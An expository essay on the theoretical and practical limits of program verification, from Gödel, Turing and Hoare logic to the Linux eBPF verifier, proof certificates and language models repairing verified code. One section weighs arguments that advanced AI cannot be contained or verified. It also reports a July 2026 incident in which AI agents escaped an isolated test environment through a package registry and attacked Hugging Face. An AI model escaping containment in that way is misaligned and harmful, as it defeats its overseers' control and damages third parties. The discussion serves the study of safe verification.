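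Rewriting d does not help either, because d differs from each pₙ on input n, so no program on the list computes d. Nobody would need such a function in practice, though, because for every function t that the system can prove total, such as 2^(2^n), any program for d takes more than t(n) steps on some input n. Otherwise, one could compute t(n), run the program for that many steps, and return its answer, or 0 if there is none. The system could prove this modified program total, and it would still compute d, which no program on the list does.

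### System F and the two readings of second-order logic

Some programming languages accept only programs that halt. System F, which Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds devised independently in the early 1970s, is a minimal language with polymorphic types such as ∀α. α → α. Every well-typed System F program halts, so its type checker is a sound verifier of termination.

Girard also showed that the System F programs this verifier accepts can compute exactly those functions on natural numbers that are provably total in second-order arithmetic. Second-order arithmetic has axioms for the natural numbers and allows quantification over sets of numbers. By the diagonal argument, System F cannot compute every total function, and one it misses is its own interpreter. This interpreter, eval(n, m), runs the n-th System F function on the number m and always halts on valid codes. But if System F could express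 eval, it could also express eval(n, n) + 1, which differs from every function in the language.

Second-order logic does not avoid Gödel's theorem, even though its axioms for arithmetic describe the natural numbers completely. One of these axioms is induction: every set that contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, contains all the natural numbers. In the standard semantics, "every set" means all sets of individuals, so any structure satisfying the axioms is a copy of 0, 1, 2, … Every true statement of arithmetic therefore follows from the axioms, including every true statement that some program never halts. But no sound, checkable proof system can derive everything that follows, because its proofs would then be a complete system of certificates for "never halts", which cannot exist.

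Leon Henkin gave another semantics in 1950, in which the set quantifiers range over a chosen collection of sets. The collection must include every set that a formula can define but may leave out others. A statement is valid if it is true for every permitted choice of individuals and sets. Under this definition, the usual proof rules are sound and complete.

Adopting Henkin's semantics does not let a verifier accept any more programs. In this semantics, the axioms of arithmetic also have models with extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones. A program that runs forever may halt in such a model after one of these extra numbers of steps. The statement that it never halts then doesn't follow from the axioms, even though it is true of every actual run. Such truths are still unprovable, but they are no longer consequences of the axioms. A user who wants to know what the program will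 do on a real machine still needs an answer about the ordinary numbers.

### Invariants that the language cannot express

A verifier can also fail on a true and easily provable statement because its assertion language is too weak. Let all variables in this program be non-negative integers:

```
a := 0; i := 0
while i < n do (a := a + n; i := i + 1)
b := 0; j := 0
while j < n do (b := b + 2*j + 1; j := j + 1)
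assert a = b
```

The first loop adds n copies of n, and the second adds the first n odd numbers. Both sums equal n², so the assertion always holds. For n = 3, the sums are 3 + 3 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5, both 9.

Many verifiers use linear arithmetic, which allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants but not multiplication of two variables. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that an algorithm can decide every statement in this language, even with quantifiers over numbers. Yet no invariants in linear arithmetic can prove the assertion, for the following reason:

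1. The proof needs an assertion R that describes the state between the two loops. R must hold in every state that the first loop can produce, so for every n it must allow a state with a = n².
2. The second loop always ends with b = n². R must therefore exclude every state in which a is not n², since the final assertion would fail from there.
3. It follows that the formula "R holds for some values of the variables other than a" is true exactly when a is 0, 1, 4, 9 or another perfect square.
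4. Any set of natural numbers that linear arithmetic can define is eventually periodic, which means that from some point on the same pattern repeats. The gaps between squares are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and they keep growing. The squares are therefore not eventually periodic, and R cannot exist.

The proof is easy if assertions can multiply variables. The first loop has the invariant a = i·n and i ≤ n. The second has b = j² and j ≤ n, plus a = n² from the first loop. But if the language has both addition and multiplication, no algorithm can decide which of its statements are true, and no checkable proof system can derive all the true ones. A designer therefore has to choose between a language in which the solver always reaches an answer and one that can state these invariants.

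### Relative completeness

Stephen Cook separated weaknesses in Hoare's rules about programs from weaknesses in the arithmetic behind them. He allowed a proof to use every true assertion as an axiom, then asked whether the rules could prove every true triple. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) gives the history.

This also requires an expressive assertion language. The strongest postcondition of P and C is the set of states in which C can end after starting in a state that satisfies P. A language is expressive if, for every P and C, one of its formulas defines this set. Linear arithmetic is not expressive, because the strongest postcondition of the first loop above includes a = n². Adding multiplication makes it expressive, because a single number can then encode a sequence of states.

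Cook's theorem, published in 1978, is that Hoare's rules, together with all true assertions, can prove every true partial-correctness triple for programs built from assignments, conditionals and while loops, provided the assertion language is expressive. The main step is finding an invariant for each loop. Edmund Clarke later simplified this step. His invariant is the set of all states from which the loop, if it finishes, ends with the postcondition true. This set contains every state that satisfies the precondition, any pass through the loop that starts in the set also ends in it, and any state in the set where the loop condition is false already satisfies the postcondition.

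For these simple programs, the incompleteness therefore comes entirely from the arithmetic, not from the rules. Replacing the oracle with a list of axioms makes the logic incomplete again. *On Completeness Results of Hoare Logic Relative to the Standard Model* (2017) cites Bergstra and Tucker's result that, among all extensions of the usual axioms of arithmetic, only the complete set of arithmetical truths makes Hoare logic complete, and no algorithm can list that set.

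Clarke proved in 1979 that, even with the oracle, no system of Hoare-style rules is both sound and relatively complete for a language that combines five features. The features, all present in Algol 60 and Pascal, are procedures that take other procedures as parameters, recursion, static scope (a name refers to the declaration around it in the program text), global variables inside procedures, and procedures declared inside other procedures.

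The proof uses programs whose variables can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1. An algorithm can then check every assertion by going through the cases, so the oracle adds nothing. If the rules were sound and complete, one could list all programs that never halt by listing the proofs of {true} C {false}, and all programs that do halt by running them. Together the two lists would decide halting. Halting is decidable for simple while programs over finite data, because they have only finitely many states. With the five features, however, a program can store an unlimited queue in its chain of unfinished procedure calls, even though each variable holds only a 0 or a 1. Clarke used this to simulate a type of machine whose halting problem is undecidable.

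Removing any one of the five features restores relative completeness, as long as procedures cannot take themselves as arguments. The case without global variables was the hardest to prove. Clarke's original argument contained a mistake, and a correct proof, more than 90 pages long, appeared only in 1989.

Refinement type systems have also rejected correct programs that use higher-order functions, which take other functions as arguments. *Automating Relatively Complete Verification of Higher-Order Functional Programs* (Unno, Terauchi and Kobayashi, 2013) gives a small example. A function `app` takes an integer x and a function f, and either calls f on x or calls itself with x + 1. The main program passes it an integer i and a function that accepts only integers that are at least i. The program is safe because x never decreases. If x is the first argument, the type of f can be "accepts every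 integer that is at least x", and the checker accepts the program. If f comes first, its type cannot mention x, which has not been introduced yet, so the refinement type systems of the time rejected the program. A better inference algorithm could not have helped, because those systems had no suitable type for it to find.

Their remedy is to add an integer parameter (i in the example) before each function argument, which the function's type can mention. They prove the resulting type system complete relative to a hypothetical prover for all of first-order arithmetic, but their algorithm for finding the types is necessarily incomplete. In *Relatively Complete Refinement Type System for Verification of Higher-Order Non-deterministic Programs*, Unno, Satake and Terauchi (2018) extend the result to programs that make arbitrary choices, and to properties such as "every run halts" and "some run never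 halts". This again assumes that the logic can encode every function the language can define.

### Solver heuristics and time

A tool may also fail to find a proof that exists in its own logic. *Local Refinement Typing* (Cosman and Jhala, 2017) describes a function that takes a non-negative integer x, subtracts 1 and then adds 1 again, so its result is non-negative. To prove this, the tool needs a type stating that the intermediate value is at least −1. Liquid Haskell built such types from a set of templates, and it rejected the function unless the user added the template 0 ≤ v + 1, which appears nowhere in the code or the specification.

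Cosman and Jhala's algorithm instead computes the most precise type for each intermediate value. For code without recursion, it accepts a program whenever suitable types exist. Recursive functions still need templates or annotations. On an existing set of safety benchmarks, the algorithm was nearly twice as fast as the old method and needed about half as many templates.

They also prove that refinement type checking is ExpTime-hard, so in the worst case any correct algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Their algorithm avoids this on the real programs they tested by exploiting how variables enter and leave scope. A time limit always excludes some provable programs, but which ones depends greatly on the algorithm.

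### Which limits affect everyday code

Programmers mostly encounter the limits of languages and solvers. Products of variables are common in ordinary code, even though the program with two loops looks contrived. For instance, if a program stores an image in a one-dimensional array, each pixel is at position row × width + column. Missing templates, missing invariants and timeouts are even more common. A failed search probably also explains the 113 Lean programs that Claude Opus 4.6 could neither prove nor refute.

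The limits found by Turing and Gödel usually arise in programs constructed for the purpose or programs that encode an open mathematical problem. Pérez-Acle looked for them in all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small machine language. Simple sound methods certified 98.2% of the programs with regard to a forbidden operation. In a second experiment, on 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed every violation among those whose status could be established. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction arises in adversarial programs rather than typical ones. Random instruction sequences are not much like real software, though, and the proofs of seL4 and CompCert are better evidence that large, useful programs can avoid these limits.

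Better AI provers find more proofs within a given budget, which helps with the limits that matter in practice, but they do not add to the set of provable statements. Kang and Kim consider any system in which a model proposes candidate proofs, a checker tests them, and the search stops after a set number of attempts. However good the model is, the search fails on infinitely many statements that have proofs.

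### From the theorems to claims about AI

Several researchers have inferred from these theorems, in recent papers, that nobody can verify advanced AI systems. Alfonseca and colleagues made a widely reported version of the argument in 2021. Their first premise is that no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would cause harm. Their second is that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so establishing its safety would require deciding the safety of every program. They conclude that containing such a machine is impossible.

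*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, accepts the first premise but points out that engineers study particular programs, which they can write to be easy to analyse. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no general procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The response rejects the second premise because designers can restrict what a system runs. It concedes that complex AI systems may still be unpredictable in practice.

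The second premise is weak for another reason too. A web browser runs arbitrary programs from strangers, and it can do so safely if none of them can access a harmful operation. The proof then has to be about the browser instead of every program, but it still has to exist. Kang and Kim discuss a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI through its package registry and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment, but there was no proof that it had no way out.

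Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue about AI systems that do the verifying. Their conclusion depends on three definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

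They prove that no system can meet all three. In the simplest case, let A be a deterministic AI system that always answers when asked whether a program halts. The program `Gödel_program` runs A on its own code, loops forever if A answers that it halts, and otherwise stops at once. If A is safe, it cannot answer that the program halts, because the program would then loop forever. Since A does not give that answer, the program halts. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof, but A can never correctly answer that the program halts.

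The human's proof is valid, but it assumes that A is safe, which A is not permitted to assume. Without that assumption, the human has proved only that "if A is safe, `Gödel_program` halts", and A could prove that too. A second verifier that takes A's safety as an axiom can accept the program. The theorem therefore limits what a system can establish about itself, but it does not identify a program that no trustworthy verifier can check. Panigrahy and Sharan also note that practical deployments may rely on less strict definitions.

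The most sweeping argument comes from Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. It has five main steps:

1. An AGI must be able to carry out any computation, and alignment is a non-trivial property of what it computes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide alignment for all such systems.
2. A logic that can describe these systems must include arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem some true statements about alignment have no proof in it.
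3. Finite hardware offers no general escape. One can check a single fixed, finite system exhaustively, although the cost may be prohibitive. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list all the statements that hold in every finite structure.
4. If a system rewrites its own code, no algorithm can decide in general whether the next version will still be aligned. This is Rice's theorem again, now applied to the property of remaining aligned.
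5. A supervisor capable of judging an AGI must itself be an AGI, so adding supervisors only repeats the problem.

A system can keep changing what it computes and still have a lasting certificate. Suppose it has a fixed checker that installs a new version of the rest of its code only if the version comes with a proof that it has the required property. By induction, every version it installs has the property, however many times it changes. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, but this does not follow from the theorems in the first four steps. Those theorems are about algorithms that must give the right answer for every system, while the conclusion is about each individual system. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a system with restricted changes falls outside the theorem, and treats the restriction as a sacrifice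 of some capacity for self-improvement. That is a fair description of the restriction, but it is much weaker than the claim that only unchanging systems can have a lasting certificate.

The fifth step does not account for the difference between finding a proof and checking one. A supervisor might need abilities comparable to an AGI's to work out the AGI's behaviour unaided, but a proof checker does not.

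*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit differently, by comparing the amount of information in an individual case with what a formal system can describe. The limit holds regardless of computing power and applies to every sound verifier whose accepted cases an algorithm can list. Like Pérez-Acle's construction, it guarantees that there are correct cases any given verifier cannot certify, but an engineer who can choose which program to deploy does not have to choose one of them.

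Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) start from Rice's theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* and conclude that one can still build infinitely many systems that provably have a property, by starting with components that provably have it and combining them only in ways that preserve it. They also propose a filter that checks each output of a model and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. The filter works only if the model always produces an output, so they recommend a step limit for the model and for any agent loop around it. Their proposal assumes a computable test of whether an output is acceptable, and they acknowledge that defining one is the main practical difficulty.

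A program subject to a simple prohibition, such as never deleting a file, always has a provably safe substitute. In a program that might delete a file, a programmer can replace the delete instruction with one that stops the program. If the original was safe, the new instruction never runs and the behaviour is unchanged. A verifier can accept the new version by confirming that it contains no delete instruction. This makes the Goldbach program provably safe without settling the conjecture. A program that legitimately deletes some files instead needs a check before each deletion, which adds to its running time.

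Pérez-Acle gives an exact condition for when such an approach works. Let P be the set of all permitted programs and O the set of programs that a gatekeeper must accept. The condition is that a complete system of certificates exists for some set A with O ⊆ A ⊆ P. If O = P, no such set exists for the forbidden-operation rule. If the gatekeeper may require a proof with every program, A can be the set of programs that have one. The practical question is then whether that set contains programs good enough for the job. For an AI system, the answer depends on whether anyone can state the desired property precisely and find a proof with acceptable effort, and none of the impossibility theorems settles either point.

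## How a safe program is rejected and how a proof rescues it

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contains a verifier that rejects safe programs for more ordinary reasons than the limits Turing and Gödel proved. It checks eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the kernel for tasks such as filtering network packets. Developers usually write them in C or Rust and compile them to bytecode, which uses a simple instruction set. When a user loads the bytecode, the verifier either rejects it or allows the kernel to run it.

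In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) list what the verifier must establish. Among other things, a program must access only the memory available to it, finish running, release any locks it takes, and never overflow the kernel's small stack. These requirements are the same for every program, so the programmer writes no specification. The programmer doesn't supply loop invariants either, and the verifier must work everything out from the bytecode.

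Linux's older packet filter checked every read from a packet at run time and stopped the program if the position was out of range, as Yu (2026) recounts in *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier*. Since 2014, the verifier has checked eBPF programs once, when a user loads them. This avoids repeated checks, but a program that the verifier cannot prove safe does not run at all.

### Intervals and known bits

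The verifier uses abstract interpretation, which means that it executes a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on actual values. The simplest description is an interval. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then:

- x + y lies in [a + c, b + d].
- x − y lies in [a − d, b − c].

If the result might overflow, the verifier falls back to the full range of the register. An operation on intervals is sound if its result includes every value that the real operation can produce. It may also include other values, which can lead to false rejections.

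Intervals work better for addition than for bitwise operations. *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues) gives the example of bitwise AND, which keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers. For any x from 142 to 145 and any y from 13 to 15, the result is 0, 1, 12, 13, 14 or 15. Applying AND only to the endpoints gives [1, 14], which is unsound because it omits 0 and 15. The smallest sound interval, [0, 15], includes ten numbers that never occur.

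The verifier therefore also records whether each bit of a register is 0, 1 or unknown. After `r = r & 3`, for instance, every bit except the lowest two is 0. Whatever r was before, it is now between 0 and 3, so the program can safely use it as an index into a four-byte array.

At a conditional jump, the verifier follows each branch separately and uses the test to narrow the intervals. It also records whether a register holds a pointer or an ordinary number. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, a program adds two valid pointers. The verifier treats the sum as an ordinary number, which the program cannot use as an address.

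Small details can make such an analysis unsound. Yu explains that in 2016 Linux stored one minimum and one maximum per register, but read the minimum as a signed number and the maximum as an unsigned one. A program could first test that a number was at most the largest unsigned value, which is always true, and then that it was at most 1 as a signed number. The verifier derived a minimum of 0 from the first test and a maximum of 1 from the second. But −8 passes both tests, so an accepted program could write outside its buffer. Linux fixed this in 2017 by keeping separate signed and unsigned intervals.

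### The 800-byte buffer

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, work through a safe program that the verifier rejects. In simplified form, it is:

```
u = get_stack(buffer, 800)
if u < 0 then return
get_stack(buffer + u, 800 - u)
```

The buffer is 800 bytes long. Each call to `get_stack` writes a record of active function calls, up to a given number of bytes, and returns the number of bytes written or a negative error code. The second call writes its record directly after the first. If the first record takes 300 bytes, the second starts at position 300 and has room for 500. In general, if the first record takes u bytes, the second can extend at most to position u + (800 − u) = 800.

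The verifier calculates as follows:

1. After the test, u lies in [0, 800].
2. The length 800 − u lies in [800, 800] − [0, 800] = [0, 800].
3. The end of the write lies in [0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600].

Since 1,600 is more than 800, the verifier rejects the program. The write could end at 1,600 only if u were 800 in the starting position and 0 in the length. The verifier can't rule this out because it stores the two intervals but not the relation between them. Known bits don't help, since any of the lowest ten bits of a number between 0 and 800 can be 0 or 1.

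Here too, the assertion language is too weak to express the necessary fact. According to Yu, the verifier has recognised copies of a register since 2020 and copies with a constant added since 2024. After `r9 = r6 + 8`, a test that narrows r6 also narrows r9. But the verifier cannot record the relation between u and 800 − u, because 800 − u is not u plus a constant. A developer could satisfy the verifier by making the buffer 1,600 bytes long, but the program would never use 800 of those bytes.

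### Refuting "P and not C"

In November 2025, Hao Sun of ETH Zurich proposed a remedy, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), to the Linux developers. Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, leaves the existing analysis in place and uses a proof only when a check fails. The procedure has five steps:

1. The verifier pauses at the failed check and traces back through the program to find the instructions that matter for it.
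2. It goes through those instructions again and records each calculation exactly, as a formula. In the example, it records the length as 800 − u instead of [0, 800].
3. It builds the formula P ∧ ¬C. The path condition P describes the tests that the program has passed on the way to this point, and the safety condition C is the check that failed.
4. It sends the formula to user space, the part of the system outside the kernel. There an SMT solver called cvc5 looks for a proof that no values satisfy the formula.
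5. The kernel checks the proof. If the proof is valid, C holds whenever P does, so the verifier updates its intervals and continues from where it stopped.

Sun calls P ∧ ¬C the refinement condition because a proof lets the verifier refine its estimates. It is a formula, not a refinement type.

For the buffer, P is 0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and C is t ≤ 800, where t is the end of the second write. The formula defines t as o + (800 − u). Here o is the starting position, which equals u after a conversion to 64 bits for the pointer arithmetic and back to 32 bits for the check. The certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes:

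| Steps | What they establish |
|---|---|
| 0 | 800 < 800 is false |
| 1–2 | u + (800 − u) = 800 |
| 3–22 | o = u, so the conversions make no difference |
| 23–24 | t = 800 |
| 25–29 | t > 800 is false |
| 30 | P ∧ ¬C, as an assumption |
| 31 | t > 800, which is the "not C" part of the assumption |
| 32 | A contradiction between steps 29 and 31 |

The proof uses 32-bit machine arithmetic, so it does not have the kind of gap that Vojdani found in the absolute-value function. It also never uses P, because u cancels out whatever its value. The earlier test `u < 0` is still needed for other checks, such as that the write does not begin before the buffer.

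Each step names one of 50 rules and the earlier steps it applies to. The checker goes through the list once and confirms that each rule permits its conclusion, that the assumption matches the formula from the verifier, and that the last step is a contradiction. Sun puts the checker at about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for a solver. The proofs in Sun's tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the checker processed the largest in less than about three seconds.

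If the solver makes a mistake or runs out of time, the program remains rejected. The kernel's safety therefore depends on the checker but not on the solver. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker before they wrote a verified replacement, Keel.

A proof can also show that the program never takes the path on which a check failed. In Sun's example, a program takes a random 32-bit number and shifts it right by 31 places, filling the empty places with copies of the sign bit. The result is 0 or −1. A bitwise AND with −134 turns this into 0 or −134. The program reads an uninitialised register only if this final value equals −136, which is impossible.

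After the shift, the verifier's signed interval correctly limits the number to −1 or 0, but its record of the individual bits marks them all as unknown. The verifier calculates the AND from that record, so it loses the interval's limit. It now allows any number whose 1 bits are all also 1 in −134, including −136, so it follows the impossible path and rejects the program. The proof that P alone is contradictory takes 715 steps and 17,244 bytes, much more than the proof in the buffer example, although a person can see the reason in a moment.

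Proof-Carrying BPF, from the same group at Rutgers University as Keel, generates the proofs earlier, during compilation. Its compiler uses a copy of the verifier to find the checks that the program will fail, then stores the proofs in the program file. The computer that loads the program therefore needs no solver. However, the program has to fail the same checks in the copy as in the verifier in the user's kernel, and verifiers differ between Linux versions.

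### How many programs BCF rescues

BCF enabled the verifier to accept 403 (79%) of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. How far this result generalises depends on how the 512 were chosen. Sun compiled the same source programs with different compilers and settings, which produced 1,588 rejected files. Many were near-duplicates, so when the verifier's log showed the same number of instructions and states for several files, Sun kept only one of them, which left 512.

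Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF in Linux, replied that many of the failures looked alike and asked which gaps in the verifier they revealed. Sun agreed that many had similar causes and attributed this to how the programs were collected. The 79% therefore shows that BCF handles the common patterns in this collection, but it is not an estimate of BCF's success rate on rejected programs in general.

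In one of the further cases in Sun's reply, a program tests a copy of a register, which establishes that the lower half of the original is at most 499. The program then keeps only the lowest nine bits of the original and uses them as an index into 501 bytes. The index is still at most 499, but the verifier has not transferred the bound from the copy to the original, so it calculates a maximum of 511 and rejects the program.

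A person can easily get this analysis wrong, as another case shows. A program subtracts 4 from a number between 0 and 255 and continues if the result is at least 2. The comparison is unsigned, so 0 − 4 wraps around to 4,294,967,292 and passes. Sun, working by hand and inviting corrections, missed this and inferred that the number was at least 6, so that a later branch for the value 0 was unreachable. The 403 acceptances don't depend on hand analysis, since a checked proof has to account for wraparound.

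Linux does not appear to have merged BCF. Sun posted the patches as a request for comments, and Starovoitov's reply began, "This is not a review yet." In October 2026, Yu's talk on the verifier still listed proof-carrying code under "Future". *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), written for the same conference, describes the current verifier as both finding and checking its proofs inside the kernel. Neither account would be accurate if the kernel already included BCF.

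### What false rejections cost developers

Jia and colleagues searched the change histories of popular eBPF projects, including Cilium, Aya and Katran, for changes that developers had made because of the verifier. They found 72 and confirmed by inspection that the original program was safe in every case. They sorted the workarounds into these types:

| Workaround | Cases |
|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program that exceeded the verifier's limits | 27 |
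| Rewriting source code so that the compiler produced acceptable bytecode | 22 |
| Restructuring code to help the verifier keep track of values | 15 |
| Avoiding a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Reimplementing a standard function | 1 |

The numbers add up to 74, apparently because they include two cases from research projects. One of these, BMC, which speeds up a widely used caching system, needed only two eBPF programs in principle, but its developers had to split it into seven. In Cilium, the compiler copied a pointer with a 32-bit instruction, and the verifier then treated the pointer as an ordinary number. The developers replaced that C code with hand-written assembly so that the compiler would not change it.

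A keyword search cannot show how often false rejections happen, and it misses every program that a developer abandoned. It does show that imprecise intervals are only part of the problem, because the most common workaround dealt with limits on program size and complexity, which BCF was not designed to remove. Sun suggests, as future work, that user space could also supply facts about loops, which the kernel would check instead of exploring the loop repeatedly.

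In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied rejections instead of workarounds. They gathered 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Linux kernel's own tests, and rebuilt each program with the same compiler and kernel version. The verifier rejected 235 of them. In 191 cases, the repair changed the program's source code, and Zheng and colleagues classify these as bugs in the program. In the other 44 (19%), the source was correct, and the repair was to the compiler or its settings (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12).

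The 19% may underestimate false rejections in this sample. Many of the 72 changes that Jia and colleagues collected also altered source code even though the programs were safe, so a classification based on where the repair was made could count such cases as program bugs. Even so, the 191 include plain mistakes, such as a missing null check (19 cases) or an index beyond the end of an object (15), so we can't assume that a rejected eBPF program is probably safe. Zheng and colleagues sort the bugs into 12 root causes and count 10 of these as specific to eBPF, so repairing them takes more than general programming knowledge.

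The error messages do little to distinguish these cases. The most frequent one, "invalid mem access 'scalar'", appeared in 28 rejections with nine different root causes. It marks where the verifier stopped, but the mistake is often much earlier, for example where the program turned a pointer into a number. Zheng and colleagues built a tool, bpfix, that searches the verifier's log for where a necessary fact was established and where it was lost.

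They then gave language models 75 programs to repair, with either the raw log or the report from bpfix. A repair counted only if the verifier accepted it and it passed tests of the program's behaviour, so a model could not succeed by deleting the offending code. On the first attempt, the models repaired the following numbers of programs:

| Model | With the raw log | With bpfix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 8 |
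| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 | 38 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 | 38 |

Given a second attempt and information about the first failure, Qwen3.6 rose to 30 with the raw log and 44 with bpfix, and GLM 5.2 rose to 47 and 52. For GLM 5.2, retrying with the raw log helped more than using bpfix's report on the first attempt. None of the three models is among the strongest of 2026, so their low scores are weak evidence of what AI systems can now do, but the difference between the two columns shows that part of the difficulty lies in the verifier's messages.

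### Other ways to accept more programs

The most direct alternative is to make the analysis more precise. Shachnai and colleagues noticed that the verifier's multiplication returned the widest possible range whenever an input could be negative. They wrote a more precise version, and Linux adopted it. In 2026, Linux 7.2 replaced the four intervals for each register (signed and unsigned, 64-bit and 32-bit) with two circular ranges that can wrap around from the largest number to 0. According to Yu, this cut the code that keeps the ranges consistent from 327 lines to 2. However, neither change helps with the buffer, because each range still describes only one register.

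A relational analysis would help. Octagons, for example, record bounds on the sum or difference of two variables, such as "start + length ≤ 800". *PREVAIL: Understanding the Windows eBPF Verifier* (2023) discusses octagons as well as polyhedra, which can prove some assertions that octagons cannot. Cai and colleagues consider these methods impractical inside the Linux kernel because they take too long and add too much code. BCF uses precise reasoning only at the checks that fail, and it runs the computationally heavy search outside the kernel.

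Other researchers want to move the whole analysis out of the kernel. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza, Zavalia and colleagues, 2025) presents VeRefine, a tool that runs in user space and infers refinement types for a program. The types serve as the certificate, and only the type checker has to run in a secure environment. When verification fails, the user sees type annotations instead of a register log. VeRefine outperformed PREVAIL on most of the industrial benchmarks in the paper's evaluation.

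Fink's design also separates the search from the check, but its certificates contain loop invariants. For a loop that reads a packet, the invariant might relate the loop counter to the current position and the end of the packet. The checker confirms that the invariant holds and that it implies every memory access is safe. Because the checker does not explore the loop repeatedly, this approach could help with the complexity limits that BCF leaves in place. Fink reports good early results on larger programs, though the prototype supports only a subset of eBPF.

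VeRefine and Fink's checker would replace much of the current verifier, while BCF adds to it. Replacement could eventually leave less code to trust. But Fink acknowledges that the proof generator and the checker need a shared definition of safety that covers every function the kernel offers to extensions, and that this definition has to change with the kernel. BCF avoids this problem by taking each safety condition from the existing verifier.

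Another option is to prove less in advance and check more while the program runs. Rex, a system by Jia and colleagues, takes this approach and does not use the eBPF verifier. Developers write extensions in the safe subset of Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors. A small runtime system handles the rest, for example by checking stack use and stopping programs that run too long. Once code compiles, developers therefore don't have to rewrite it for a second verifier. However, the kernel's safety now depends on the Rust compiler being correct, and a fault that a verifier would have found at load time may instead stop the extension while it is running.

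*BeePL* (Priya, Besson and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. BeePL is a language whose type system guarantees termination and some forms of memory safety. Where types are not enough, as with array bounds that depend on the input, the compiler inserts run-time checks. The compiler extends CompCert and comes with a proof that it preserves the program's behaviour.

One can also transform a program until the existing verifier accepts it. *DOOM in the kernel, or fibers in eBPF* (ayles, 2026) presents a compiler that does this automatically for large C programs. An unmodified Linux kernel accepted and ran its compiled version of the video game DOOM, which one would not expect to fit the verifier's limits on loops, stack size and pointers. The compiler also handles the database SQLite and the programming language Python. The transformation adds some work at run time, but it saves developers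 from rewriting the program by hand.

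## How AI systems write code that a verifier will accept

The compiler that got Linux's verifier to accept DOOM transforms a program by fixed rules. When a verifier rejects a language model's program, the model can choose how to respond: it can correct the code, add a loop invariant, switch to another algorithm or try a different proof, and then run the verifier again. Most systems that produce verified code repeat this cycle until the verifier accepts the program or the budget runs out.

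### The generate, verify and repair loop

Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, describe a typical system, built for the Why3 verifier. It works in four stages:

1. **Specification.** The model reads a task in English with a few examples, and writes a precondition and a postcondition. It also turns each example into a lemma, and Why3 has to prove these lemmas to confirm that the specification agrees with the examples. The system then freezes the specification.
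2. **Code.** The model writes a program, and the system runs it on the examples. If the program fails, the model may repair or replace it, within a budget of five attempts.
3. **Proof hints.** The model adds loop invariants, assertions and lemmas. For each loop it also names a quantity that decreases on every pass, which proves that the loop ends. Why3 then attempts the proof.
4. **Repair.** If a condition fails, the model reads the verifier's output and revises the hints. It may do this twice.

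The system freezes the specification so that the model can't remove an error by weakening the postcondition until the program meets it. A frozen specification can still be wrong.

A failed condition is hard to interpret. Yu and Martins note that the code may be wrong, an invariant may be too weak, the termination argument may be missing, or the solver may lack a fact that the program relies on. Tests help to separate these cases with little effort. LeetProof, presented in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026), runs each new program on random inputs and checks the results against the specification before it attempts a proof. It can test loop invariants the same way. These tests catch wrong code and false invariants, but they cannot catch an invariant that is true but too weak.

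An AI system should sometimes stop after a failure, because the task itself may contain a mistake. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes an audit of a Lean benchmark in which AI agents could report an "issue" instead of a failure when they could argue that a mistake in the task made the proof impossible. The agents often needed this option, because 80 of the benchmark's 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

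### A loop that needs another invariant

Feng and colleagues give a small program that decides whether a natural number n is *not* prime. In simplified notation, it is:

```
if n ≤ 1 then return true
i := 2; ret := false
while i*i ≤ n do
  (if n mod i = 0 then ret := true); i := i + 1
return ret
```

The postcondition is that the result is true exactly when n is not prime, where a prime is a number greater than 1 with exactly two divisors. Suppose a model's first attempt has only the invariant that i is at least 2 and that `ret` is true exactly when some number d with 2 ≤ d < i divides n.

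The invariant holds before the loop, since there is no such d yet and `ret` is false. Each pass preserves it by testing i before moving to i + 1. But the exit check fails, because the invariant allows a state where n = 7, i = 8 and `ret` is true. The invariant holds there because 7 divides itself and is less than 8, and the loop stops because 64 is more than 7. The program would then report that 7 is not prime.

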